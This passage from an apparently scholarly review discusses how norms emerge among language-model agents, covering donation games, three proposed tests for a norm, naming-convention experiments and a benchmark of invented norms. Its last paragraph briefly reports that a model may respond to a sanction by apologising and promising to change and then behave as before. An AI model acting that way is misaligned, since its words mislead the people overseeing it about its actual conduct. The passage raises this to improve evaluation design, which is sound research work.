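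Payoffs alone do not explain how much models cooperate, however. Anagnou and Salge describe a game in which models decide how much to donate to one another, and each new generation writes its strategies after reading advice from the most successful players. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o, although both had the same payoffs and goal. Some of the difference must therefore have come from the models themselves.

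To decide whether a group of agents has a norm of its own, Anagnou and Salge propose three tests:

1. Do the agents come to behave alike?
2. Does the pattern disappear if the agents can no longer reward or punish one another?
3. Do groups that start in similar conditions sometimes settle on different patterns?

The second test has one exception, for a pattern that the same community enforced in the past. Under this definition, a norm is a pattern that the agents themselves maintain, so a designer's rule alone is not enough.

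A pair of the utilitarian learners in the dilemma fails the second test. Each cooperates because its reward favours cooperation whatever its partner does. A pair of self-interested players passes the second test if they cooperate only because each would answer defection with defection. That pair also passes the third test if similar pairs sometimes end up in mutual defection.

In an experiment with 24 language models, pairs of models gained 100 points for choosing the same name and lost 50 for choosing different ones. Each population settled on one name, but not always the same one, so Anagnou and Salge count this as a norm, though one whose rewards and penalties came from the prompt. A later study found that in populations above a certain size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. Such cases fail the third test because the models' existing preferences determine the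 result.

Invented norms address the first concern, since a model can't recall a norm that nobody has written about. The second remains, because *NormGym*'s designers still set the penalty for a violation. The norms are also deliberately arbitrary, so the benchmark cannot test whether an agent understands what a norm is for and when to break it, as Bench-Capon and Modgil's driver does at the parked car.

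A designer could also use an invented norm in the dilemma. Suppose the actions have neutral labels, and a hidden norm forbids defection only in even-numbered rounds, with a fine of 7 and a 50% chance of detection. Against a partner that doesn't react to its moves, an agent that has learned the norm defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones. An agent that always cooperates never violates the norm either, but it earns 15 points less over ten rounds. Measuring both points and violations would therefore distinguish an agent that has learned the norm from one that is merely cautious. Moral regret could not make this distinction for Tennant and colleagues' models.

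The designer should run such a test many times and vary the wording. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites evidence that models' verdicts on moral dilemmas often change from one sample to the next, and when only the wording changes. Anagnou and Salge add that the test should count what agents do rather than what they say, because a language model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then act as before.
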